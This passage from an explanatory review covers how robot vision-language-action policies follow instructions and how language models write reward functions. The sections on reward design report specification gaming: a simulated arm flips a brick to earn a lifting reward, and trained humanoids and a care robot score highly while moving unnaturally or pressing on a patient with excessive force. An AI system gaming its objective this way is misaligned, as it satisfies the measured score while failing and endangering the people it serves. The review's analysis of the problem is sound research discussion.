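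which is the logarithm of the fraction in their version of Bayes' rule. It is large when the planned action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. When the robot runs, it uses only the second pass, so the method adds no delay.

On four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. But each task has its own objects, so the gain may not mean that the robot uses the words to choose between tasks. The extra term can also achieve little if every training scene determines its instruction, because log p(ℓ | v) is then already close to its maximum of 0, and no action can make the instruction easier to guess.

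Guo and colleagues tested LangForce and three other remedies on RoboFollow's 16 object-property tasks. The policy trained with LangForce had lower intent scores than π0.5 at every level: 65.1 versus 93.6 at L0, 6.3 versus 75.7 at L1, 18.6 versus 37.8 at L2, and 0 versus 45.8 at L3.

The second remedy was a better VLM. The one in π0.5 answered 3 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while Qwen3-VL answered 19. But a policy built on Qwen3-VL scored only 6.3 at L1 and 14.8 at L3. Training it to answer questions about pictures at the same time, to preserve this ability, didn't help consistently either. This comparison probably understates the value of a better VLM, because π0.5 had already learned from a lot of robot data.

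The last remedy, classifier-free guidance, computes the movement with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. At the stronger of two settings, it lowered π0.5's score in the familiar scenes from 93.6 to 43.6. Guo and colleagues suggest that in a scene with 16 possible tasks, the movement predicted without the instruction is a mixture of guesses, so the difference is mostly noise.

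Chen and colleagues had more success by changing the training data. They argue that a policy will keep treating a sentence as a label unless the same sentence sometimes requires a different movement in a visibly different scene. After ordinary training on 400 demonstrations, a real robot arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 35 of 40 after training in pairs on the same number of demonstrations, arranged to provide such contrasts.

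The contrast has to be visible to the camera. An early version mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks then fell from 94% to 24%.

### Narrow training and newer models

Most of these failures occurred in policies that researchers had trained further on small, repetitive datasets, and such training can narrow what a model learned earlier. RoboFollow's 3,750 demonstrations come from only six starting scenes, apart from shifts of a centimetre or two. Doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 hardly changed the gap between familiar and new instructions. Using five wordings per task instead of one raised π0.5's intent score at L3 from 41.5 to 53.0 but brought no consistent gain at L2. Guo and colleagues did not train on more varied layouts, which would be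 a more relevant test, and they don't rule out that broader data would close the gap.

More varied training seems to help. Zhang and colleagues found that before any training on LIBERO, naming an object directed π0.5's attention to the object's new position, while the older π0 had lost this ability during its general robot training. π0.7, which learned from more diverse data with more detailed text, follows instructions better still. On the paraphrases from LIBERO-Para, the more recent open models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) succeeded in 51% to 82% of attempts without any training on paraphrases. The models that handled new wording best were not the ones that handled visual changes best, so improving one ability may not improve the other.

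### Learning the words before the pictures

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) taught a policy what movement words mean before showing it any images. Before trying this, they trained a policy in the usual way on short commands such as "move upward to approach the target". With the matching image, 98% of its movements went in roughly the commanded direction. The share fell to 63% without the image. It fell to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, below the 50% expected by chance, so the policy could follow the image over the command.

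Their remedy starts from 9,560 existing demonstrations. A vision-language model cut these into short segments and described each one, for example as "transport the object horizontally to the left". People then checked the segments and kept 33,116, which average 46 frames, compared with 288 for a whole demonstration. In the first stage of training, the policy predicts the movement from only the description and the state of the robot's joints and gripper. It then learns the actual tasks with images.

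Lin and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm in three tasks: pressing one of four buttons, putting a book in one of three shelf positions and placing a drink in one of nine cells. Within each task, the starting scene was the same for every target, so only the words identified the right one. The table gives the success rates in percent, with 20 attempts per task.

| First stage of training | Button | Book | Drink | Average |
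|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 | 40 | 38.3 |
| Segments with images | 50 | 40 | 55 | 48.3 |
| Segments without images | 85 | 65 | 95 | 81.7 |
| Both kinds mixed | 75 | 85 | 90 | 83.3 |

The second and third rows used the same segments and descriptions, so neither extra data nor more detailed text can explain the difference between them. The two best averages differ by one attempt out of 60. In simulation, the gain was smaller on LIBERO, where the scene determined most of the tasks. The best version raised success from 92.9% to 96.3% there, and from 69.7% to 87.5% on another benchmark, MetaWorld.

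## Instructions about how to do a task

A robot told to put a carrot on a plate and to "grasp the carrot by its green end" can grasp the other end and still succeed on an ordinary benchmark, which checks only where the carrot ends up. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore no evidence that a policy follows instructions about how to do a task.

Park and colleagues, who work at the South Korean university KAIST, tested this directly in October 2026. They start from a condition that an accurate how-level instruction should meet:

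I(A\*; L_how | O, L_what) > 0

Here A\* is an action that accomplishes the task, O is what the robot observes, and L_what and L_how are the two parts of the instruction. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Even when a robot can observe the scene and has been given the task, the extra sentence about how to do it narrows down which actions will work. A policy that uses this sentence should succeed more often than one that doesn't, or at least as often.

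### Corrections and their reversals

The tests used five existing policies on four tasks for a simulated arm in SimplerEnv, such as putting a spoon on a towel. Three of the policies are general-purpose. The other two, InstructVLA and LangForce, were designed to follow task instructions more closely.

In the first test, offline correction, Park and colleagues collected failed rollouts and gave the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro a video of each one, along with a simulator timeline of the gripper's height and its distance from the object. The model wrote one or two sentences of advice, for example that the gripper should move further right to line up with the spoon's handle before closing. In a separate step, it reversed everything in the advice that a robot could act on. In the reversed version, the gripper should move further left, towards the bowl of the spoon, after opening.

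Each failed rollout then ran again from the same starting position in three ways: with a new random seed and the original instruction, with the original seed and the correction added, and with the original seed and the reversed correction added. The table gives the percentage of these reruns that succeeded.

| Policy | Failed rollouts | New seed | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
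| π0 | 133 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| **General policies, pooled** | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| **Instruction-following policies, pooled** | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

For every policy, retrying without advice worked better than retrying with it. But that comparison changes both the seed and the text, and any unfamiliar sentence might make a policy perform worse. The correction and its reversal have the same seed and form, and differ only in what they recommend. If "further right" is the correct advice, a policy that follows it should recover far more often than when told "further left". The general policies recovered 50 times out of 390 with the correction and 46 times with its opposite.

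The two instruction-following policies recovered 20 times with the correction and 10 times with the reversal. Four of the five policies recovered more often with the correction, so the words may have had a weak effect, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five.

Park and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When all three conditions used the new seed, the five policies together recovered 10.8% of failures with the correction and 10.5% with the reversal, against 20.9% with no added text. Length alone did not explain the drop either, since a neutral sentence of about the same length, which only urged the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, gave 19.7%. Apparently an irrelevant sentence disturbs the movement about as much as a new seed does, while advice about grippers and directions does harm whether or not it is reversed.

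The robot received each correction at the start, although the model had written it for the moment just before things went wrong. This mismatch could be another objection, but corrections did no better in the 40% to 47% of failures where the critical phase began at the first step.

A model wrote all of the advice, so its quality matters too. Park and colleagues watched 50 of the failures themselves and judged that the correction had identified the cause in 44. They thought the robot could carry out all 50 corrections. A few bad corrections can't explain why good advice and its opposite produced such similar results. But "further right" doesn't specify how far, so a robot could follow the advice and still miss the handle, which makes success an imprecise measure of whether it followed the advice.

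### Advice during the task

The second test, online intervention, is closer to how a robot might receive advice in use. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, checked the camera images every eight steps while the policy ran. In one version it acted as a corrector, adding a sentence only when it detected a failure. In the other it described the next motion at every check.

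The general policies succeeded in 69.4% of rollouts without help, 68.2% with the corrector and 56.5% with constant guidance. The instruction-following policies succeeded in 62.8%, 61.5% and 45.8%, respectively. The corrector's effect is too small to distinguish from chance, but constant guidance clearly lowered the success rate. Some of that drop may come from wrong advice, because an adviser model of this size makes mistakes and the manual check covered only the offline corrections.

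### One sentence per demonstration

One possible cause is that the networks pay too little attention to the added text. Park and colleagues measured how much attention each word of the correction received relative to each word of the task instruction. The ratio ranged from 0.41 in InstructVLA to 1.03 in LangForce, yet neither policy clearly benefited from the correction. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a network uses, but this result led them to suspect that the problem was the training data the policies had in common, in which each demonstration had only one instruction.

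Park and colleagues tested this by changing only the text. BridgeData V2, a large collection of demonstrations on real robots, already had public annotations that identify the subtask and the motion at every moment. They used these annotations to divide 43,771 demonstrations into segments, and a language model wrote a sentence for each segment. One begins "Move down over the spoon in the basket" and then describes how the gripper closes. This produced 272,662 sentences, about six per demonstration. They then trained two versions of each of the five policies, one with only the original instructions and one with the segment sentences added, which they call enriched instructions.

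The test compared the arm's path after a correction with its path after the reversed correction. If the correction was "right", the first path should lie further to the right. A policy that ignores the words would pass about half the time. Policies trained on the original instructions passed in 52.7% of cases, and those trained on enriched instructions passed in 84.4%. The typical gap between the two paths was 0.15 centimetres with the original instructions and 1.74 centimetres with the enriched ones.

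This is good evidence that the policies can learn to respond to directions and that their usual training data doesn't teach them to. The effect on success was much smaller in the pooled percentages for the five policies.

| | Original instructions | Enriched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recovered: new seed | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| Failures recovered: correction | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| Failures recovered: reversed correction | 3.8 | 9.6 |
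| Success without guidance | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Success with corrector | 49.2 | 52.6 |
| Success with constant guidance | 37.8 | 50.8 |

Enriched training removed most of the harm that advice had done, but advice still didn't reliably help. Only InternVLA-M1 recovered significantly more often with correct advice than with reversed advice (21.0% against 13.1%). Across all five policies, reversed advice rescued almost as many rollouts as correct advice, although the arm usually moved as instructed. Many of these failures probably depended on small chance variations in the grasp that a sentence about direction could not fix.

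Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with longer prompts. In the policies trained on the original instructions, the neutral sentence did nearly as much harm as a correction, with 6.3% of failures recovered. But familiarity with length can't explain the 84.4%, because the correction and its reversal make the prompt longer by a similar amount. The enriched sentences both describe movement and change as the demonstration proceeds, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more.

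### SIMPLER-IN

Since success on the standard tasks says so little about how-level instructions, Park and colleagues built a benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, in which the robot can find out how to do the task only from the instruction. It has three tasks, with 24 rollouts each:

- **Path:** Transparent panels stand beside the carrot, and the camera image doesn't show them. The instruction says which side is open, for example "approach the carrot from the far side". The gripper must not pass over a panel.
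- **Grasp:** The robot must pick up the carrot by either the green or the orange end.
- **Place:** The robot must put a spoon on either the far or the near half of a towel.

A hand-written program solved every task, so all of them are physically possible. The next table covers only the rollouts in which the policies completed the basic task, and shows the percentage in which they also followed the instruction about how to do it.

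| Version of the five policies | Path | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0 | 54.5 | 52.5 |
| Original instructions | 0 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| Enriched instructions | 0 | 35.3 | 44.4 |

In Grasp and Place, a policy that ignored the instruction would be right half the time, and no version did clearly better than that. In Path, one of the panels always stands between the carrot and the plate, so a robot that takes the direct route will always cross it. The zeros there show that the policies kept to their usual route, not that they did worse than chance. They also don't measure how robots would cope with glass in a kitchen, because real transparent objects are often partly visible.

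The content of the enriched sentences explains much of the failure. About 83.5% of them mention a direction of motion, but only 0.004% (around 11 of 272,662) identify part of an object by its colour, and only 0.24% mention the far or near part of something. The policies learned little beyond the kind of how-level instruction that the new text contained. RoboFollow's results on path constraints support this, since policies there failed on new combinations of familiar words.

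Park and colleagues studied only one type of robot, one simulator and short pick-and-place tasks, and they fine-tuned only part of each network. Fine-tuning more of each network on more varied sentences might give better results.

### Training with more varied commands

Training on demonstrations that reach the same goal in different ways seems to help. For *ExecVLA*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people opening a drawer fully, halfway or slightly, and grasping a carrot by the top or the bottom, and gave each version its own instruction. Their policy first outputs text describing the goal and the manner. It then generates the movement from two sets of codes, one for the overall motion and one for finer details.

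The policy followed the specified manner in 70.4% of simulated trials and 65.0% of trials on a real arm. Earlier policies given the same instructions reached the goal about as often but were much worse at following the manner. The policy's written text affects how the arm moves. When Han and colleagues replaced it with text that didn't match the instruction, the policy followed the manner in only 48.6% of simulated trials and 42.4% of real ones, though the robot still mostly reached the goal.

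A simpler version without the written text or the two sets of codes reached 61.5% in simulation, so the contrasting demonstrations probably produced much of the ability. A third dataset gave the highest score, 76.5%, but it consisted of existing LIBERO demonstrations with more detailed labels. A policy could do well on it by repeating the movement it had learned for each task.

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used the same Bridge recordings as the KAIST group, but with a real arm and a much wider range of commands. Software expanded 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. Some name a subtask or a single motion, such as "move left". Others give the pixel coordinates of an object, or a list of points in the image for the gripper to follow. During training, one of these commands replaces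 the usual label.

The robot completed nearly 100% of the tasks when a person watched it and changed the command as needed, at most once every two seconds. It did worse when the person could use only one kind of command, and worst with ordinary task labels. Motion commands were the most useful single kind. Coordinates worked best for objects that the robot's policy didn't recognise by name.

In the KAIST results, by contrast, detailed advice rarely raised success. But the person in this experiment could see what had gone wrong and try another command, and a pixel coordinate specifies a location more precisely than "further right". The commands also came in forms the policy had been trained on. The near-perfect score shows what the arm can do under good supervision, which a one-shot instruction doesn't provide.

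### How π0.7 learns about manner

Physical Intelligence took a broader approach with π0.7, which it released in April 2026. As Ai and colleagues explain, its prompt specifies how to do the task as well as what to do, and much of the how-level information is not in the user's sentence. Besides the overall task, the prompt can contain:

- **Subtask text**, which describes the current step, such as "pick up the peeler".
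- **Subgoal images**, which show what the cameras should see at the end of the step. During training, some are real images from later in the recording. When the robot is working, a second network, the world model, generates them from the current view, the subtask text and the metadata.
- **Metadata**, which describes the whole recording: how long it took, how good the performance was on a scale up to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake.

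The metadata makes poor recordings usable for training. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 partly on failed and clumsy attempts, and a policy that imitated all its training recordings equally would sometimes be clumsy. With the metadata labels, the policy can learn what a poor performance looks like without reproducing it when prompted for a good one.

Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the policy can later work with whichever parts it receives. Only a quarter of the examples in each training batch include subgoal images, because a picture of the near future makes the next movement much easier to predict. Of the examples with these images, 30% omit the subtask text. All the metadata is missing from 15% of examples, and each metadata item has a further 5% chance of being left out.

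While the robot works, the software specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes. It sets the speed separately for each task, using a duration shorter than 85% of the recordings. The robot receives new subgoal images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. The world model has 14 billion parameters and takes about 1.25 seconds to generate a set of images on four high-end graphics processors. The robot keeps moving during this time.

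### Instruction following in π0.7

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in 14 scenarios, each with three to six consecutive instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. All three policies could handle simple requests such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did much better on unusual ones such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". Generated subgoal images further improved its performance on the unusual requests.

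Two other tests required the robot to go against patterns in its training data. In that data, robots had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The new instruction was to do the opposite with 12 objects, and π0.7 did this considerably better than the earlier models. The other task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the robot had learned only to move it from the fridge to the microwave. The generated images were essential for this task. The instruction contained everything the robot needed, but it seems π0.7 could act on it reliably only after the world model had turned it into a picture.

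These tests mostly concern instructions about what to do. The ablations, in which the company removed part of the system or its data, provide more evidence about instructions on how to do it. Without metadata, π0.7 was slower and less successful at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The company also trained eight versions on laundry data, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings, each with and without metadata. With metadata, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without it, adding recordings could make the policy worse.

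The variety of the robot data also mattered. Removing the most diverse 20% substantially lowered performance on short new tasks, while removing a random 20% lowered it much less. The company reports success rates often above 90% on tasks from training and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

In one such combination, two large industrial arms folded T-shirts, although the training data showed only smaller robots doing this. The human operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper, but π0.7 used a vertical grip that suited the larger arms and that no one had described in words. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for experienced operators trying the large arms on this task for the first time.

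The design makes π0.7 more capable, but it leaves the speaker without control over several decisions about how to do the task. If someone says "carry the mug slowly", the prompt could also request a fast performance, because the published procedure sets the requested speed from past recordings of the task. The subgoal image might show the gripper on the rim because the speaker never mentioned the handle, or because the planner omitted it from the subtask. The quality score reflects the annotators' idea of a good performance and covers the whole recording, whereas a reward function could have a separate term for spilled coffee.

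### Verbal coaching

A person can also take the planner's place and give π0.7 one step at a time, which Ai and colleagues call coaching. When the instruction was "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with commands such as "open the air fryer". The earlier models followed such coaching poorly. After several sessions, the company trained a planner on the coach's sentences, and the robot could then do the task alone about as well as with live coaching. This required no new recordings of the arm's movements.

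It is debatable how new the task was. Ai and colleagues found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with related recordings from DROID, a public dataset, but they regard these as quite different from the sweet potato task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, an arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. That is close to loading a sweet potato. The coach may therefore mainly have brought out skills the robot already had. This would still be useful to an owner, but it would be weaker evidence that words can teach a robot a new way of moving.

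### Where the two studies disagree

The findings conflict most clearly on advice given during a task. Constant guidance lowered the success of the KAIST group's general policies by about 13 percentage points, while step-by-step coaching helped π0.7 finish tasks that it couldn't finish alone. But the KAIST adviser was a small model that had to give advice every eight steps, while π0.7's coach was a person who knew how to use the appliance. The newest Physical Intelligence model in the KAIST study was also π0, which is several versions older than π0.7 and learned from much less varied text.

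The sentences also had different purposes. "Open the air fryer" specifies what to do, even if it is a step in a longer task, whereas the KAIST corrections were about how to do it, such as where to move the gripper and when to close it. π0.7 could therefore succeed with coaching and still respond poorly to "grasp the carrot by its green end".

The two groups largely agree on the cause. Both found that a policy learns too little from a single short label per recording, and both added text about individual steps. Physical Intelligence did so on a far larger scale and also added pictures and metadata, which makes it hard to tell how much the words contributed. Its experiments compared π0.7 with earlier models and with versions that lacked some of the data or context, but they didn't compare an instruction about how to do a task with its opposite. A fair test would keep the scene, the metadata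 and the subgoal images fixed, change "by the handle" to "by the rim", and record where the gripper goes.

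## Writing a reward function from an instruction

A reward function can penalise spilled coffee separately from everything else, but only if someone writes that penalty and decides how much it counts.

### A reward for the mug

Suppose a simulator supplies the distance d in metres between the base of the mug and the centre of the coaster, the mug's tilt θ in degrees, and whether the gripper is holding the mug. A short reward for "put the mug on the coaster" is then

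r = −d + b − wθ

The success bonus b is 1 at every step when the mug stands on the coaster and the gripper has let go, and 0 otherwise. The term −d rewards the robot for bringing the mug closer, and w sets the size of the tilt penalty. Only the bonus comes directly from the instruction. The distance term is meant to make learning easier, and the tilt penalty is included because the mug may be full.

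In a hypothetical attempt of 100 steps, the mug starts half a metre from the coaster. A hurried robot gets it there in 20 steps at a tilt of 30 degrees and spills the coffee. A careful one takes 40 steps and tilts the mug by 2 degrees. A third never touches the mug. Without discounting, the careful robot loses 10 points for distance, gains 60 for success and loses 80w for tilting. The table gives the totals for four values of w.

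| Tilt weight w | Hurried | Careful | Never touches the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 75 | 50 | −50 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 49.2 | −50 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 42 | −50 |
| 2 | −1,125 | −110 | −50 |

If the penalty for tilting the mug is zero or very small, the highest-scoring behaviour spills the coffee. If the penalty is very large, the highest-scoring behaviour is to leave the mug alone, because even a careful robot tilts it slightly. Someone watching that robot might conclude that it had not understood the instruction. A mix-up of units can also cause a spill. If the designer chose a weight of 0.1 for tilt in degrees but the simulator reports radians, the penalty is about 57 times weaker than intended, and the robot again scores highest by hurrying.

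A missing term or condition matters as much as the weights. If the bonus did not require the gripper to let go, the robot could hold the mug on the coaster indefinitely and collect every point. The reward also has no term for the laptop, so the robot loses no points for pushing it off the table.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A reward with only the success bonus is called sparse. It is faithful to the instruction but hard to learn from. An untrained robot moves more or less at random and will almost never put a mug on a coaster, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and gives it no hint of what to change. Designers therefore add terms for partial progress, such as −d, a practice called reward shaping.

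Shaping can change which behaviour is best. In the table's first row, the distance term accounts for 5 of the 25 points by which the hurried robot leads. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this problem. It adds

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

to the reward at each step, where x is the state before the step, x′ is the state after it, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. With Φ = −d and γ close to 1, the robot earns a little for each centimetre it moves the mug towards the coaster and pays it back for each centimetre it moves the mug away. Over a whole attempt the terms cancel except for the first and last, so the route makes no difference to the total.

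Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that shaping terms written without such a method usually change which behaviour earns the most reward. The tilt penalty is meant to do this, since the designer wants the careful robot to score highest. In the code, however, a term that expresses what the designer wants looks much like one that only helps learning.

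### A robot that flipped its brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give a well-documented example of a hand-written reward that went wrong. A simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The final reward had these parts:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers near the first brick | 0.125 |
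| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Moving towards the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising smoothly |
| Carrying it towards the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, rising smoothly |

With only the reward for stacking, the arm made no progress. With an added reward for grasping, it slowly learned to grasp. A further reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm learned to stack only after the researchers added the smooth terms. Trained policies then stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

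Popov and colleagues' earlier reward functions produced behavior they did not expect. In one version, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point. A point on the brick's underside rises when the brick turns over, so the arm can earn a reward based on that point's height without lifting the brick. In another version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A third version produced a grip unsuitable for stacking.

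In a 2020 blog post, DeepMind attributes such behaviour to errors in specifying the task rather than faults in the learning algorithm. The flipped brick fits that description well, but the arm that would not let go is a less clear case, because an arm that has never stacked anything has never received the larger reward for doing so.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the shaping. They started practice attempts at random points along the path of a policy that had already succeeded, sometimes with the brick almost in place. The sparse reward was then sufficient, and the arm learned the task within a million steps. But this method requires a policy or a person that can already do the task.

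### The reward design problem

In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto gave the designer's task a formal definition, which later work on language models has adopted. A reward design problem has four parts:

- M, the world model: the possible states and actions, and how actions change the state.
- 𝓡, the space of reward functions from which the designer can choose.
- A_M, the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained in M.
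- F, the fitness function, which gives a finished policy a score.

The aim is to find

R\* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises E[F(A_M(R))]

where E is the average over the chance events in training. For the mug, F could be the share of 100 test rollouts in which the mug ends up on the coaster with no coffee spilled. R is the proxy reward, and F stands in for the true reward. R does not have to resemble F. It only has to produce a policy that F scores highly.

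A reward function that works with one learning algorithm may fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food and water in different corners, where an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They compared 5,196 reward functions and found that changing the algorithm or its settings largely reshuffled the ranking.

Their survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then had 30 experts design a reward function for the grid world by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of the experts, the behaviour that earned the most reward was not the behaviour they wanted, and 68% overfitted their rewards to their own choice of algorithm or settings.

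Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to experts mistakenly rating how good each situation was, when the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for having eaten, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. Although the order is sensible, an agent that stands at the water and drinks continually collects nearly 0.9 per step, more than it would average by walking back and forth to eat. If experts make such mistakes with four numbers, a robot has good reason to treat a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants, as in inverse reward design.

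### Language to Rewards

A language model can do some of the designer's work. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, argue that instructions translate more easily into rewards than into motor commands, because people usually describe the result they want rather than the force at each joint. Their system uses rewards of the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

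where s is the state and a the action. Each rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target ψᵢ, nᵢ converts the difference into a penalty that is never negative, and wᵢ is the weight. If a four-legged robot should raise its body to height ψ, for example, the difference is h − ψ, where h is its current height.

Engineers wrote the list of quantities in advance, and GPT-4 sets their targets and weights in two stages. It first fills in a template that describes the movement in words, then a second prompt tells it to translate the description into code. A planning program repeatedly works out the next few movements that would earn the most reward. Since there is no policy to train, the user can see the result immediately and ask for changes.

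The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. A method that had the language model combine ready-made skills handled 50%. However, the approach can express only what is on the engineers' list, so if tilt isn't on it, no wording of the instruction will keep the mug level.

The numbers are also a weak point. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, describe a case in which the language model set a robot's body height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk. Its explanation, when they asked for one, was that the value was arbitrary and needed adjusting to the robot. Their remedy keeps the model's choice of terms but fits the numbers to its rankings of rollouts. They assume that the model prefers rollout i to rollout j with probability

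P(i ≻ j) = exp(βR(i)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

where R(i) is the total reward of rollout i and β sets how consistent the rankings are. The software looks for weights that make the observed rankings likely. This improved training on nine simulated tasks.

The mug example shows why rankings are informative. If someone ranks careful first, hurried second and never touching the mug last, w must lie between about 0.05 and 0.21. If they rank never touching the mug above spilling the coffee, w must lie between about 0.21 and 1.25. Most people could say whether they would rather have a spill or a mug in the wrong place, even though few could say how large the penalty for each degree of tilt should be.

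### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed the fixed list and let GPT-4 write the whole reward function as a Python program. Their method works as follows:

1. The prompt contains a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables. It leaves out any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions, each of which reports its terms separately.
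3. The software trains a policy with every candidate that runs, and F scores the policies.
4. The best candidate goes back into the prompt, together with a text summary of how F and each term of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

Each search has five rounds and tries up to 80 reward functions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. The summary in step 4 helps because a low score alone doesn't show what went wrong. For instance, if the mug's distance from the coaster never changes and the tilt penalty stays at zero throughout training, the penalty may be so heavy that the robot has learned not to touch the mug. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the F scores, performance on a set of nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

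Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot, and report that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in the detailed results they describe Eureka as equal to or better than the experts on 24 of the 29. Eureka did even better when it started from an expert's reward, including when that reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

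Eureka's reward program must be able to read the relevant state variables, which a real robot would have to measure, and its search needs F. A person giving an instruction in a kitchen supplies neither. For the 20 two-handed tasks in the test, F was a yes-or-no check for success that the benchmark's designers had already written. Eureka found rewards that made these known goals learnable, but it did not have to work out from a sentence what would count as success.

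F also determines which parts of a reward survive. If F measures only whether the mug is on the coaster, the hurried robot and the careful robot both get full marks. GPT-4 may add a common-sense tilt penalty, but if the penalty slows learning, the search will probably select a candidate without it. The search can therefore discard the terms that express what the speaker took for granted.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and that many tasks have no F. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote comments for GPT-4 in place of the automatic summary. The resulting humanoid ran somewhat more slowly than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its safer, steadier gait.

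### Doing without a given F

Some newer methods have a language model define success as well. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which gives the model descriptions of the robot and the goal but no source code. The model writes three separate programs for judging the trained policies, and LEARN-Opt selects the candidate with the most votes.

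Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five simulated tasks. LEARN-Opt's best results were about as good as Eureka's or better. But on every task, both methods' average results were worse than those from the simulator's standard reward, so a user would need several runs and a way to pick the best one. The experiment used hand-written measures to pick the best runs, so it still relied on F for the last step.

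The most extensive comparison so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh. They ran six published methods under matched conditions and found few consistent differences between them. They also tested 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped, and all four were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model. Extra rounds of search brought diminishing gains, probably because later rounds mostly adjust weights.

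The researchers combined a few simple choices to build two methods that ranked first and second over 21 tasks. The second-ranked method searches without the benchmark's score, using a vision-language model's rating of pictures from the rollouts instead. A search can therefore succeed without a given F, although the researchers used benchmark scores on four of the tasks to choose the method's settings.

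They then rated videos of the policies themselves to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and all 9 moved unnaturally. Two hand-scripted policies scored about as well by hopping backwards and rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Only two people rated the videos, but that much force is clearly unacceptable. The benchmark's measure of success left out how the robot should do the task, and a better search would not have corrected that omission.

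### Rewards for how a robot moves

Some instructions are mostly about how to do a task. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot told to trot forward, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. If the reward mainly measures forward speed, the robot can instead pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs.

ROOT trains a policy with each candidate reward, and a model that can interpret video describes how the movement differs from the request. Like *RF-Agent* (2026), another reward-design system, it stores its attempts in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier reward when later changes make results worse. On three difficult gaits, the robots matched the required pattern of footfalls 51% of the time on average. Removing the record of earlier attempts reduced this to 11%, and also removing the video feedback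 reduced it to 2%. A trot learned in simulation also worked on a real robot.

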